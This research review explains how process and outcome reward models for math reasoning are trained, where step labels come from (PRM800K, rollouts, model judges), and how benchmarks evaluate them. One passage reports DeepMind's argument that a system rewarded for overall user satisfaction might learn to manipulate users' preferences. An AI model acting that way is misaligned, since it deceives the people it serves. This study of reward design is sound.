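# Human and automatic labels for the correctness of reasoning steps

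## Step labels, their sources, and the reward models trained on them

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out their working, which often contains mistakes, sometimes even when the final answer is right. A reward model is a second model that reads a problem and an attempted solution and returns a score. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy (the model that writes the solutions) to produce solutions that score highly. Bad scores do harm in both uses, and the quality of the scores depends heavily on the examples used to train the reward model.

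An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study from OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, checked the final answers automatically, and trained an ORM to predict the result of the check. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally distinguishes the two kinds of supervision. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees the full text of each solution and whether it succeeded, but no labels on individual steps. Process supervision adds those labels. Without them, the learner has to infer where a failed solution went wrong.

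The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes the central challenge for process reward models (PRMs) as getting reliable step labels without having people annotate every step.

A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a paragraph, that a reader can judge on its own. In practice, line breaks mark where steps begin and end. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to start each step on a new line, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*) split solutions at double line breaks. Step size therefore depends on how the writer formats the solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *PROCESSBENCH*) found that some solutions were split into fragments too short to be complete thoughts and others had several deductions in one paragraph,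 so they had a language model redo the paragraph breaks before annotation began. Step size affects the labels because one error anywhere in a long paragraph makes the whole paragraph wrong.

### Training on step labels

Developers usually build a PRM from an existing language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a number. Lightman and colleagues kept that part and had the model produce a single token standing for the label. Both models make each prediction after the last token of a step, when they have processed only the problem and the solution through that step. One pass over a solution yields all its step scores.

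Write *r*ₜ for the score after step *t*, a number between 0 and 1, and *y*ₜ for the label of that step. Training on a solution of *T* steps minimises the cross-entropy loss, here in the form that Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

If the label is 1, only the first term counts, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If the label is 0, these losses swap. If the label is a fraction, the loss is lowest when the score equals that fraction. Zhang and colleagues instead used squared error for fractional labels, which is also lowest there. Over a large dataset, the model's score for steps it cannot tell apart settles near their average label. The formula doesn't refer to correctness, so the model learns to predict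 whatever the labels record.

Some PRMs write a critique of a step before they score it. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these generative in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. The training objective they give for generative PRMs still includes the cross-entropy term on a step label, so the choice of label matters there too.

### Where the labels come from

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released. It contains about 800,000 labels, with each step marked positive, negative or neutral. Such labels are expensive because the annotators have to be able to follow the mathematics.

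Final answers are easy to check when an answer key exists, but an outcome label applies to the whole solution. The crudest way to get step labels from it is to copy it onto every step. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM in this way, labeling every token in a solution as right or wrong according to the final answer. A solution that reached the right answer through faulty steps was therefore labeled right throughout.

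Rollouts extract more from the same answer key. A rollout is one attempt to finish the solution from a given step onward, and the model that makes the attempts is the completer, a term from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*. The completer writes *K* endings, and a program compares their final answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ with the correct answer *a*\*. The share of successes is the soft label; the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does:

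$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

Researchers call this procedure Monte Carlo estimation. It requires computation instead of annotators. Wang and colleagues and the Qwen team both used eight rollouts per step, which comes to 48 rollouts for a six-step solution.

A language model can also act as the judge. It receives the problem and the solution, with an instruction to check each step, and its verdicts become the labels. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as the judge. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to rate steps good, neutral or bad, much as the human annotators of PRM800K did. A judge can work without an answer key, but the accuracy of its labels is limited by how well it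 understands the problem.

### Two steps, labelled each way

Take an invented example. A model has to compute 17 × 24 and writes three steps:

1. 17 × 20 = 340.
2. 17 × 4 = 78.
3. 340 + 78 = 418, so the answer is 418.

The second step is wrong because it gives 17 × 4 as 78 instead of 68. The correct final answer is 408. Suppose a completer continues the solution eight times from the end of step 2. Six rollouts keep the 78 and answer 418, while the other two correct it to 68 and reach 408. A human annotator marks the step negative, but the rollouts give it a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25.

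In a second invented example, which shows the opposite case, the policy makes a correct and clever substitution in a competition problem, then goes wrong a few lines later. The annotator marks the substitution positive, but the completer also goes wrong in all eight rollouts, so both rollout labels are 0.

| Source of the label | "17 × 4 = 78" (wrong step, 2 of 8 rollouts succeed) | The substitution (correct step, 0 of 8 succeed) |
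|---|---|---|
| Human | negative | positive |
| Final answer of the solution itself | 0 | 0 |
| Rollouts, hard label | 1 | 0 |
| Rollouts, soft label | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model judge | negative, if it catches the slip | positive, if it can follow the argument |

Xie and colleagues call the first case a false positive and the second a false negative. Both arise because the annotator checks whether the steps written so far are correct, while the rollout label measures success probability, the chance that a given completer reaches the right answer from there. That chance changes with the completer even though the mathematics stays the same. With a completer that never rechecks its arithmetic, the label of "17 × 4 = 78" drops to 0. With a stronger completer on the competition problem, the substitution may well get a 1.

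Hard labels also depend on chance in sampling. If a correct step has a success probability of 5%, all eight rollouts fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the step gets a hard label of 0. A wrong step with a success probability of 25% gets a hard label of 1 about 90% of the time. More rollouts make the estimate of the success probability steadier, but that probability still doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

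Whether these labels are wrong depends on what their makers meant by a good step. Wang and colleagues defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and by that definition 0.25 is a reasonable estimate for the faulty multiplication. It is misleading only when someone takes it as a judgment of whether the step itself is correct. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the term PRM for a model that evaluates the current step and call a model that predicts success a value model. However, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some of the literature defines PRMs as models that predict success.

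Human labels can also involve predicting whether a step will help reach the solution. Under the PRM800K instructions, a correct step was "positive" only if it also made progress towards the solution, and other correct, easily checked steps were "neutral". Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive in nearly all their experiments, which removes most of this prediction from the labels.

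### Why labelling usually stops at the first error

The third step of the invented solution, 340 + 78 = 418, is correct as addition but wrong as a statement about 17 × 24, so its label depends on how correctness is defined. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a step label as validity given the preceding steps, and the addition passes under that definition. An annotator who asks whether the solution is still on a correct path would fail it. Zheng and colleagues give the same reason for marking only the earliest error in their benchmark, ProcessBench. In their example, a solution finds *x* = 2 where *x* is 3, and later lines may follow every rule of algebra while still using the false value.

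Most datasets avoid the question by labelling nothing after the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for doing this. It simplified the comparison with outcome labels, because both kinds of label carry the same information for a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake for an incorrect one. It also limited the work, since labellers must find a mistake anyway to establish that a solution is wrong. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to rollout labels and deleted every step after the first 0. But the first 0 can come after the actual first error. In the multiplication example, step 2 has a hard label of 1, so if no rollout recovers from step 3, the first error is recorded at step 3, one step too late.

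Cutting off the labels also gives the loss a neat reading. A flawed solution now has labels 1, 1, …, 1, 0, with the 0 at the first error, step *j*. Gadetsky and colleagues write the training objective directly in terms of that position:

$$\log p(j) = \log(1-r_j) + \sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

This is the earlier cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, ending at step *j*. If a PRM scores the first two steps of the multiplication 0.98 and 0.10, it assigns a probability of 0.98 × (1 − 0.10), or about 0.88, to the first error being in step 2. The probability of no error is the product of all the step scores.

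### Two tests of a reward model

In the first-error test, a reward model must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or indicate that there is none. Experts mark the correct answer beforehand. The answer from a process reward model (PRM) is the first step it classifies as incorrect. If the PRM gives continuous scores, this is the first step that scores below a chosen threshold.

ProcessBench, the usual benchmark for this, reports accuracy separately for flawed and for flawless solutions and combines the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

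$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times A_{\text{flawed}} \times A_{\text{flawless}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{flawless}}}$$

A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K located the error in 48.0% of flawed solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and cleared 90.1% of the flawless ones. Its F1 score is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6. The ordinary average would be about 69. The harmonic mean stays closer to the weaker of the two figures, so a model cannot do well by waving everything through: one that never reports an error gets 0% and 100%, an average of 50 but an F1 score of 0. (Elsewhere in machine learning F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity.)

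In the best-of-N test, the policy writes *N* solutions to each problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A program then grades that solution by its final answer alone, without checking the steps. The natural baseline is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer and needs no reward model. The highest possible score is the share of problems for which at least one of the *N* solutions is right. *N* ranges from 8 in the Qwen team's experiments to 1,860 in the largest test that Lightman and colleagues ran.

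Using a PRM to pick a solution requires combining its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues used the product. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. It weighs slightly against long solutions, since four steps scored 0.95 each give 0.81 and ten give 0.60. The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step, so it gives both solutions 0.95. The choice made little difference in their best-of-1,860 test, where selecting by the product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. Wang and colleagues used the minimum and cited Lightman and colleagues for it, although Lightman and colleagues used the product by default. Xie and colleagues used the average for most of the models they compared.

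The choice matters more with rollout labels, because each score already forecasts the outcome of the whole solution. Suppose a PRM trained on soft labels gives the four steps of a correct solution 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, as the way to the answer becomes clearer, and gives a rival solution 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The rival scores higher on both the product (0.26 against 0.24) and the minimum (0.6 against 0.5), because the first solution looked uncertain early on. Only the last score ranks the first solution higher. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked clearly better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and worse than both for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. This pattern does not always hold, as Gadetsky and colleagues got marginally better results from the last score with a PRM meant to judge correctness. Using only the last score also makes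 a PRM work much like an ORM, with one number at the end standing for the whole solution, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this departs from what a PRM was meant for.

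## Labels inferred from the final answer: DeepMind's 2022 study and its successors

A best-of-N test gives full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) counted such cases separately in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their DeepMind study compared human feedback on reasoning with feedback on final answers alone. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions.

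The study reports two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that a system answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. A program can check final answers, but finding trace errors requires human readers, so two raters reviewed 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten systems. One flawed solution, about the number of face masks a man uses in two days, includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but reaches the correct answer, 12.

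### The human step labels

Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and a solution written by the policy, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect or made it impossible to reach the right solution without undoing that step. The second criterion depends on what could follow the step, so even these human labels didn't measure only correctness. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistake and all later steps got "incorrect".

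Twenty-one of 91 candidate annotators passed an entrance test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. Uesato and colleagues later discarded the work of four annotators who disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, and their work provided 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because the budget was small, Uesato and colleagues had chosen only problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong.

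Solutions with right answers were harder to judge. The two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but most of these solutions were sound, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. One annotator rejected a solution because it had a blank step before the answer, though the researchers considered it correct.

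The outcome labels required no annotation. For the ORM, the policy generated 96 solutions per problem, about 680,000 over the 7,118 training problems, and every step got the label of its solution's final answer. The PRM was trained on the human labels, but because there were so few of them, its training started from the finished ORM, so it benefited from both kinds of label.

### What the two kinds of feedback achieved

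The study used human feedback both as solutions for the policy to imitate and as step labels for the PRM. Instead of imitating human solutions, the policy could start from a prompt with five worked examples and learn from its own solutions. In the purely outcome-based version, it trained on those that reached the right answer. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

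| Training of the policy | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions with high ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
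| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating human solutions barely changed how often the policy answered correctly, but it cut trace error from 19.8% to 11.4%. Human step labels made much less difference. With the policy held fixed, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. The drop in trace error is well within the uncertainty of the ratings, since the ORM's trace error is 0.6% if both raters must object to a solution and 8.3% if one objection is enough. OpenAI's later study found a clear advantage for human step labels on harder problems.

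The paper's best-known result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, doesn't compare human labels with outcome labels either. The 14.0% belongs to PaLM-540B, an earlier Google model that worked from a few examples in its prompt. The 3.4% belongs to the policy that imitated human solutions and then trained with the ORM. Its reward model had learned only from final answers. (The paper's conclusion credits the 3.4% to the system that chose solutions with the PRM, but the results table gives 3.5% for that one.)

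### How an ORM can learn about steps

An ORM trained on final answers did almost as well as a PRM at avoiding flawed reasoning. A test by Uesato and colleagues on 162 held-out solutions may help explain why. The ORM's predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

This is partly because the ORM scores each step without seeing the later ones. Suppose that, after two of six steps, 70% of solutions with a correct opening go on to reach the right answer and hardly any with an early mistake do. The ORM's best scores are then 0.7 for correct openings and near 0 for faulty ones. If any score above 0.5 counts as "correct", the 0.7 matches the human label every time but the outcome label only 70% of the time.

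This explanation does not apply to the last step, where the answer can be checked. There, the two labels differ only when faulty reasoning has led to a right answer. Even on this step, the ORM's predictions were closer to the human labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. The trace error rate supports this view. It is measured only on solutions with right answers, so a reward model that checked only the answer could not lower it, yet choosing solutions with the ORM reduced it from 11.4% to 4.4%.

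This depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers. Where faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer, training does not teach an ORM to score it low, and the researchers caution that their finding may be specific to the domain.

### Their advice on when to use each

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. If only the answer matters, outcome feedback requires far less supervision, since a final answer takes one to four tokens per problem and a written solution takes hundreds. But a tutoring system has to show students correct steps, and a reader may be unable to trust a factual answer without seeing its sources.

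Process feedback also requires people who understand the work. Judging the individual decisions in a chip design takes an expert, whereas anyone can compare finished layouts by power consumption. The paper also gives a safety argument for process feedback, which its experiments don't test. A system rewarded for overall user satisfaction might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, the system gets no reward for an action's later effects on their preferences. Mathematics is poorly suited to testing for this problem, because a bad step usually spoils the result, whereas manipulating users can raise their satisfaction score.

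### Copying the outcome onto every step

Later methods try to get step scores from outcome labels without any human labels. The simplest still give every step the same label as the final answer, which marks some correct steps as incorrect and some incorrect steps as correct. In one GSM8K problem, a baker aims to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, a total of 65, so he falls 55 short. Solution A below condenses an output from the 2022 study, and solution B is invented.

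| Step | Human label | Copied outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A1: subtract 20, 15, 12 and 18 from 120 | correct | 1 |
| A2: 120 − 55 = 65 | incorrect | 1 |
| A3: he sold 65, so he is short by 120 − 65 = 55 | incorrect | 1 |
| B1: 20 + 15 + 12 + 18 = 65 crates sold | correct | 0 |
| B2: 120 − 65 = 45, so he is short by 45 | incorrect | 0 |

In solution A, step 2 gives total sales as 55 instead of 65, and step 3 treats the crates left over as the crates sold. The two errors cancel, so all three steps get a 1 even though two of them are wrong. Solution B begins with a correct sum, which gets a 0 because the next step contains a mistake.

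Over many solutions, these labels still carry usable information. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed what a model learns from them under squared error. If *n* training solutions share the opening *x* and have outcomes *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, each 0 or 1, the ideal score *f*(*x*) is their average:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

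The ideal score for *x* is the share of solutions beginning with *x* that end correctly, which estimates the policy's success probability from that point. If seven of ten solutions that begin with B1 reach the correct answer, 55, the ideal score for B1 is 0.7, whatever label it got in solution B. This score resembles a soft rollout label but doesn't require running rollouts from every step. However, long openings seldom recur word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outcome labels may require a considerably larger dataset than step labels do.

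Yu and colleagues called the model an outcome-supervised value model (OVM) and used it to guide the policy as it generated a solution. The policy proposes several next steps, the OVM scores them, and only the highest-scoring partial solutions are continued. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, picking the best of 96 candidates after every step raised final-answer error by about 1% with the PRM and 3% with the ORM, compared with picking the best finished solution. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety among the candidates. Yu and colleagues could keep several partial solutions at once, and they reported the best result across the different numbers of partial solutions they tried keeping.

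On GSM8K, the OVM guided the policy no better than a PRM trained on whether each step was logically correct. With 20 candidates, 65.8% of the solutions in the final round were right with the OVM and 65.9% with the PRM. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, the OVM guided the policy well but the PRM failed.

This is because a correct step in the Game of 24 can still make the answer unreachable. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 4 + 6 = 10 is correct arithmetic, but 10, 1 and 1 cannot make 24, whereas 4 × 6 = 24 leaves only two multiplications by 1. Labels for logical correctness and labels that also required a step to contribute to the right answer agreed in only 56.9% of cases in the Game of 24, against 98.6% in GSM8K. A correct step in a grade-school word problem is therefore nearly always a useful one, which also helps explain why the results of DeepMind's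 ORM and PRM were so close. A PRM trained on the stricter labels, which required steps to be both correct and useful, did slightly better than either alternative on GSM8K, at 67.4%, and learned faster than the OVM in the Game of 24.

### Step rewards from the ratio of two models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, also train only on whole solutions but build the reward so that it splits into steps by itself. They start with two copies of a language model. One, the reference model π_ref, stays as it is; training changes the other, π_θ. The reward for a solution *y* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to its text, multiplied by a constant β. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm turns into a sum over steps:

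$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}}_{\text{reward for step } t}$$

In one version, training converts *r*(*y*) into a number between 0 and 1 and fits it to the outcome label with cross-entropy loss. The step rewards are a by-product, hence the name implicit PRM. If π_θ assigns the wording of a step twice the probability that π_ref does, the step's reward is β × log 2, or 0.035 at the β of 0.05 that the researchers used. If it assigns half the probability, the reward is −0.035.

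The theoretical case rests on an identity. Add up the step rewards through step *t* and call the sum *q*ₜ. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways π_ref might finish the solution. Yuan and colleagues read this as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, and so as the value of the step. They also show that *q*ₜ lies between the average of *r* over these endings and its maximum, the counterparts of the soft and the hard rollout label.

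But *r* is the reward that the model has learned, not actual success. The identity holds because the probabilities π_θ assigns to possible continuations add up to 1, so it would also hold for a model trained on random labels. It shows that the step scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, but experiments are needed to show whether the step scores are accurate.

The experiments used best-of-N on MATH problems, with solutions from three policies. The strongest implicit PRM, trained with Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of a right and a wrong solution, averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for a PRM trained on rollout labels for the same data. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4%, and the rollout PRM took 38.8 times as much computation to label and train as that version did. Further training on the rollout labels did not improve the implicit PRM, but Yuan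 and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and their way of using them may not have been the best.

The unmodified reference model, which had already gone through preference training at Meta, averaged 45.8% when its own probabilities served as the score, so training on outcomes added about five points at most. Because best-of-N grades only the final answer, none of these figures measures how well an implicit PRM finds a wrong step.

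### Outcome-only labels since 2025

Results from 2025 are mixed. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes values learned from copied outcomes as needing less computation than rollout labels but being less accurate. In its best-of-N tests on three mathematics datasets, an ORM scored on average 1.0 to 1.6 points below a PRM trained on a language model judge's labels, and 0.1 to 1.6 points below a PRM trained on rollout labels, depending on the underlying model.

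Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, took on the harder job of finding the first wrong step. They too copy the outcome onto every step, but they treat the resulting labels as unreliable. For each step their model divides a probability of 1 among three options: right (*p*ʳ), wrong (*p*ʷ) and a "buffer" (*p*ᵇ) for steps it cannot settle. With *y* as the copied label, the loss for a step before the last is

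$$L_t = -\left[\,y \log(p^r_t + z_t\,p^b_t) + (1-y)\log(p^w_t + z_t\,p^b_t)\right]$$

where *z*ₜ is a random switch, equal to 1 with probability *p*ᵇ and otherwise 0.

Step B1 is the correct sum with a copied label of 0. If the model gives it 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for the buffer, the loss with the switch on is −log 0.4, or 0.92, because the buffer counts towards the label. With the switch off, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. With the switch on, the model can therefore reduce its loss by moving probability into the buffer, without raising the probability of wrong for a correct step. For the last step, where the outcome label is most trustworthy, Sun and colleagues remove the buffer and multiply the loss by a weight above 1.

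The switch is meant to stop the model from putting everything into the buffer. The proof that it works is not convincing, because a model that put everything into the buffer would always draw a 1 and incur no loss on any step but the last. The experiments are better evidence. With a fifth of the training data, the method's average F1 on ProcessBench was 28.5 without the switch or the extra weight, 34.3 with the switch alone, and 49.1 with both.

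Trained on all the data, FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on rollout labels for the same collection of problems scored 28.9, and one trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5. EurusPRM, which Sun and colleagues trace to the implicit-PRM work, scored about 31. Training on outcome labels thus came within four points of training on human labels, but the result is fragile. Raising the weight on the last step from 3 to 5 lowered the score from 49.1 to 35.9, and doubling the training data from 20% to 40% lowered it to 41.7. FreePRM did best when it flagged every step with a "right" score below 0.9, and its F1 fell sharply above that threshold. Sun and colleagues compared weights and thresholds on ProcessBench itself, so the 53.0 is probably somewhat too high.

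The average also hides the benefit of human labels on harder problems. FreePRM scored 74.2 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on PRM800K, but it scored lower on MATH (58.8 to 62.6) and on olympiad problems (39.0 to 50.7). On the olympiad problems, FreePRM accepted 67.8% of the flawless solutions as correct, while the PRM with human labels accepted 87.3%.

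## Human labels: how PRM800K was made and what it showed

The human labels that FreePRM could not match on olympiad problems come from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built at OpenAI. They wanted to repeat DeepMind's comparison of process and outcome supervision using a stronger policy, harder problems and more labels (about 800,000, compared with DeepMind's 9,856). Their policy was a fine-tuned GPT-4, and their problems came from MATH, which ranges from pre-algebra to American high-school competition level.

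### The labelling task

Labellers rated each step of a solution positive, neutral or negative, which the data files record as +1, 0 and −1. They also saw the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped them clear up misunderstandings. Lightman and colleagues withheld the reference solution, which DeepMind had shown its annotators, to avoid biasing labellers towards one way of solving the problem.

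OpenAI published the raw labels and annotated one record as a guide. The problem in that record is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The correct answer is 40,000, but the policy's 16-step solution ends at 320,000.

| Step | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1. States the goal: find the largest whole number that divides both | 0 |
| 2. Suggests factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors | 0 |
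| 3. Claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| 4 to 16. Factors 20! and works out the answer | none |

Step 3 is wrong because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The labeller rated no later steps in this solution, but did rate four alternatives to step 3 that the policy had also written. One repeated the false factorisation and got −1. The other three, including one that suggested using a factor tree, got 0. Labelling the whole record took 4 minutes and 38 seconds.

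### Two definitions of "neutral"

The paper defines the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it is for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In Appendix D, positive and neutral steps must both be correct, easy to verify, reasonable and appropriate in context, but only positive steps make progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

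The two definitions give different labels to real steps. Step 1 in the record above restates the goal. It is unambiguous but got a 0, and OpenAI's comment gives the same reason as the appendix, that the step isn't incorrect but makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text but could well be negative under the appendix, where any unreasonable step is negative.

OpenAI also released the instructions that labellers followed in the main phase of the project, which agree with the appendix. Their ratings are Great, Okay and Bad. Okay steps are correct but redundant or stalling, such as those that repeat a known fact or only offer encouragement. One example asks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Steps that list the last digits of 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on are rated Great at first, because the list helps to reveal a pattern. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the labeller should switch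 to Okay, because by then the solution should have stated that the digits repeat. Labellers could choose "Unsure" for steps that the instructions didn't cover. OpenAI reports that labellers rarely flagged a step they didn't know how to rate.

The instructions also clarify what a human label measures. A correct step is still Bad if the reader needs pencil and paper to check it, because the solution should have explained it better; verifying a Great step should take about 30 seconds. An idea that a smart person might try is Great even if it fails later, as long as the failure isn't obvious from the start. Such a step could easily get a rollout label of 0. An obvious dead end is Bad even if every statement in it is true. A PRM800K label therefore records whether a competent reader would accept the step as written. This is close to correctness, with some allowance for clarity and good sense,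 and it depends much less than a rollout label does on whether the solution is likely to reach the answer.

The rule is stricter for the last step. Suppose a solution to *x*² + *x* = 0 factors the equation as *x*(*x* + 1) = 0, divides by *x* on the stated assumption that *x* is not 0, and answers *x* = −1. The division is Great or Okay, but the answer is Bad because the solution omits the case *x* = 0. Similarly, if a proof that all solutions are whole numbers stops after finding −1, its last step is Bad, even though the claim is true and a program that checked only the conclusion would pass the proof.

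Later work uses both definitions of "neutral". The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes the neutral label as a way to defer the annotator's uncertainty in borderline cases. In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) use the appendix's definition for their own human labels on quantitative reasoning questions. They label a step neutral if it is correct but doesn't help to reach the conclusion, and negative if it is irrelevant. About 10% of their labels are neutral, ranging from 3% to 14% across six datasets. They then use only the predicted probability of "positive" as the reward, so a correct but unhelpful step gets a low reward, much like a wrong one. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model judge use the same three categories, but they count every step before the first bad one as correct.

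Lightman and colleagues tested whether the choice matters. Their PRM predicts a probability for each of the three labels, so they could count neutral steps either way without retraining it. The table gives the share of problems solved in the best-of-1,860 test.

| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

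With 500 test problems, the largest gap in this table is four problems, too few to say which method is better. The test also can't measure the benefit of the third label, because a solution with redundant steps can still end with the right answer. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) uses the label to score steps for redundancy as well as validity. Math-Shepherd, a dataset of rollout labels, is less suitable for that because it has only two classes.

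### Two phases of collection

In phase 1, the policy proposed several candidates for each step and the labeller rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write the step. The process was slow because many candidates were nearly identical and some solutions contained long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. Phase 1 yielded about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

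In phase 2, the policy wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. This phase ran in ten rounds, which the paper calls generations. In each round, the policy wrote several solutions per problem, the current PRM ranked them, and the labellers received the highest-ranked of those with a wrong final answer. Lightman and colleagues then retrained the PRM with the new labels before the next round.

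They call these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. If the PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong final answer, it must have misjudged at least one step, and a human label can identify which. A solution with an obvious error would teach the PRM less. Not every phase 2 solution had a high absolute score, though. The PRM gave only 0.011 to the one that ends at 320,000.

Choosing solutions in this way made the dataset lopsided.

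| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 solutions probably reached the correct answer so often because labellers steered them past every bad step. Most of the correct solutions in phase 2 are there because the researchers deliberately included them or because the program that checks answers had wrongly rejected them. Most individual steps in phase 2 are still correct, since a flawed solution tends to begin with several sound steps and labelling stops soon after the first bad one.

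The full release contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, Lightman and colleagues dropped the labels used for quality checks and those where the labeller couldn't complete the task, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. MATH's own training set had too few problems, so they moved 4,500 of its 5,000 test problems into PRM800K and kept the other 500 for testing. A PRM trained on this dataset has therefore seen most of the MATH test set, and evaluating it on those problems would overstate its performance.

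### Quality control

In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) said that OpenAI found its labellers among PhD students in mathematics and physics. Before phase 2, each candidate rated 30 screening questions and had to agree with the researchers' "gold" labels at least 75% of the time. Each of the ten rounds then included 10 to 20 check problems, mixed at random among the ordinary ones. The researchers used the results to remove labellers whose work had got worse and to write guidance on common mistakes.

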